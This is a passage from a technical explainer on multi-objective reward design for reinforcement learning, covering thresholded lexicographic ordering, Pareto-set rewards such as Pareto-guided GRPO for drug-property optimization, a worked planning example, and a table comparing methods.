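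The drawback is that the order is absolute. If no answer reaches 0.9 for safety, the smallest difference in safety outweighs any difference in accuracy. Exact ties are rare when scores are finely graded, so accuracy has almost no influence until the policy has learned to be safe. The designer also has to rank the constraints, which makes sense for safety and brevity but makes little sense for 20 chemical groups.

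With pass/fail scores, a lexicographic order is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each weight is twice the next. For 21 constraints, the first weight would be about a million times the last. Any reward weighted this way gives the lower constraints a negligible signal whenever the higher ones vary.

Thresholds also cause trouble when a task has several steps. Dornheim states that the usual algorithm requires the task to end after a limited number of steps and the rewards with thresholds to arrive only at the end. Space Traders meets both conditions, but applying the threshold at each step still led to an inferior plan.

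Vamplew and colleagues give another example, from earlier work on planning, where a threshold at each step is too strict. After a first action that costs 1, the planner reaches branch 1 with probability 0.2 and branch 2 with probability 0.8. It must minimize cost while succeeding at least 60% of the time.

| Branch | Plan | Cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 50 | 1.00 |
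| 1 | Cheap | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Careful | 30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Cheap | 0 | 0 |

If every branch must reach a 60% success rate, the planner has to choose the careful plan in both, which costs 35 on average and succeeds 80% of the time. If only the overall rate matters, it can use the cheap plan in branch 1, which lowers the average cost to 27 and the success rate to 70%. The right choice again depends on whether the requirement applies to each case or to the average. A reward for a complete molecule or answer avoids this difficulty because the algorithm compares finished outputs.

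Changing a threshold usually means training again. With five possible thresholds for each constraint, three constraints give 125 combinations and 20 give about 95 trillion. Dornheim's method, gTLO, trains one network that takes the thresholds as input, so what it learns for one setting can help with others. Earlier research he cites found that this kind of sharing needed less data than separate training runs when there were more than five preferences.

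### Keeping a set of Pareto-optimal outputs

If nobody can say in advance which compromise is best, the designer can postpone the decision. A *Pareto-set method* looks for many Pareto-optimal, or undominated, results, and the user chooses among them afterwards. Dornheim defines a *Pareto coverage set* as one policy for each undominated combination of expected scores. Checking whether one result dominates another requires no weights and doesn't depend on the scores' units, because it uses only the order of the results on each score.

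Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective ADMET Optimization in Generative Drug Design*, turned this idea into a reward for GRPO. ADMET stands for how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and for its toxicity. Their method works as follows:

1. It predicts the properties of two million known molecules.
2. It sorts them into layers. The first layer contains the molecules that no other molecule dominates, the second contains those that only the first layer dominates, and so on.
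3. It keeps 3,000 varied molecules as a reference set, because comparing each new molecule with the full front would take too much computation.
4. A new molecule earns 1.0 if no reference molecule dominates it. Lower ranks earn 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and then the reward declines slowly to a minimum of 0.05.

A separate penalty discourages molecules with a structure that the policy has already produced many times.

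Nguyen and colleagues say the method handles between 1 and 22 objectives, but their benchmark has only two, solubility and toxicity. The method achieved the highest hypervolume of the six tested, but only 67% of its molecules were distinct, compared with 100% for three of the others. The benchmark also left out a newer version of REINVENT that runs many weighted sums and filters the results, so it doesn't show whether Pareto ranking beats a well-chosen set of weights.

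Success with two objectives is weak evidence of success with 22, because outputs rarely dominate one another when there are many objectives. Suppose a group of 64 outputs has independent, finely graded scores. With two objectives, about five outputs are undominated on average, so the ranking separates good outputs from bad ones. With 21, the chance that a given output beats another on every score is one in two million, and almost every group consists entirely of undominated outputs. If the reward depended only on ranks within the group, all the outputs in such a group would earn the same reward. Comparing new molecules with a reference set of 3,000 helps little, because each molecule in the set has only a one in two million chance of dominating a new one.

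Multi-step tasks add further difficulties. Vamplew and colleagues explain that an algorithm that keeps a set of undominated values for every situation could find the best plan in Space Traders. However, the size of the set varies between situations, so an ordinary neural network can't store it easily. Existing algorithms also don't always identify which action continues the user's chosen plan after a random event. They can also run out of memory, as Pareto Q-learning did in the Four-Room environment.

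A Pareto-set method also does not use pass marks. A highly soluble but toxic molecule gets the full reward if nothing in the reference set is both at least as soluble and less toxic. If the pass marks are known, the designer can cap each score at its pass mark. The undominated outputs are then all full solutions, provided that a full solution exists. The average of the capped scores is highest for the same outputs and takes much less computation. Keeping a Pareto set is most useful when the constraints conflict or nobody has decided how strict they should be.

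### The options compared

| Method | Assumes | Fixes | Leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | Positive, graded scores on a common scale | Much of the compensation for a failed constraint | Compensation when there are many constraints; weak signal from very bad outputs |
| Minimum or soft minimum | Reliable scorers and comparable scales | Compensation, completely for the minimum and partly for the soft minimum | Little or no credit for progress on other constraints; errors in the lowest score |
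| Sum of log-sigmoid scores | A sensible reference point and, for the "and" interpretation, independent judgements | Excess credit from uncapped scores | Large surpluses that outweigh narrow failures; very low scores given in error |
| Lagrange multipliers in training | Achievable targets and a suitable step size | Weights guessed before training | Joint satisfaction; oscillation; constraints that no sampled output meets |
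| Multipliers during generation | Contributions that add up token by token | Outputs that fall behind on a constraint | Unlisted requirements; early tokens that the model can't revise |
| Thresholded lexicographic order | A clear order of priority | Important constraints losing to minor ones | Weak signal for low priorities; chance in multi-step tasks |
| Pareto set | Few objectives and a user who can choose later | Compromises that no weights select | Pass marks; rare dominance with many objectives; memory and computation |
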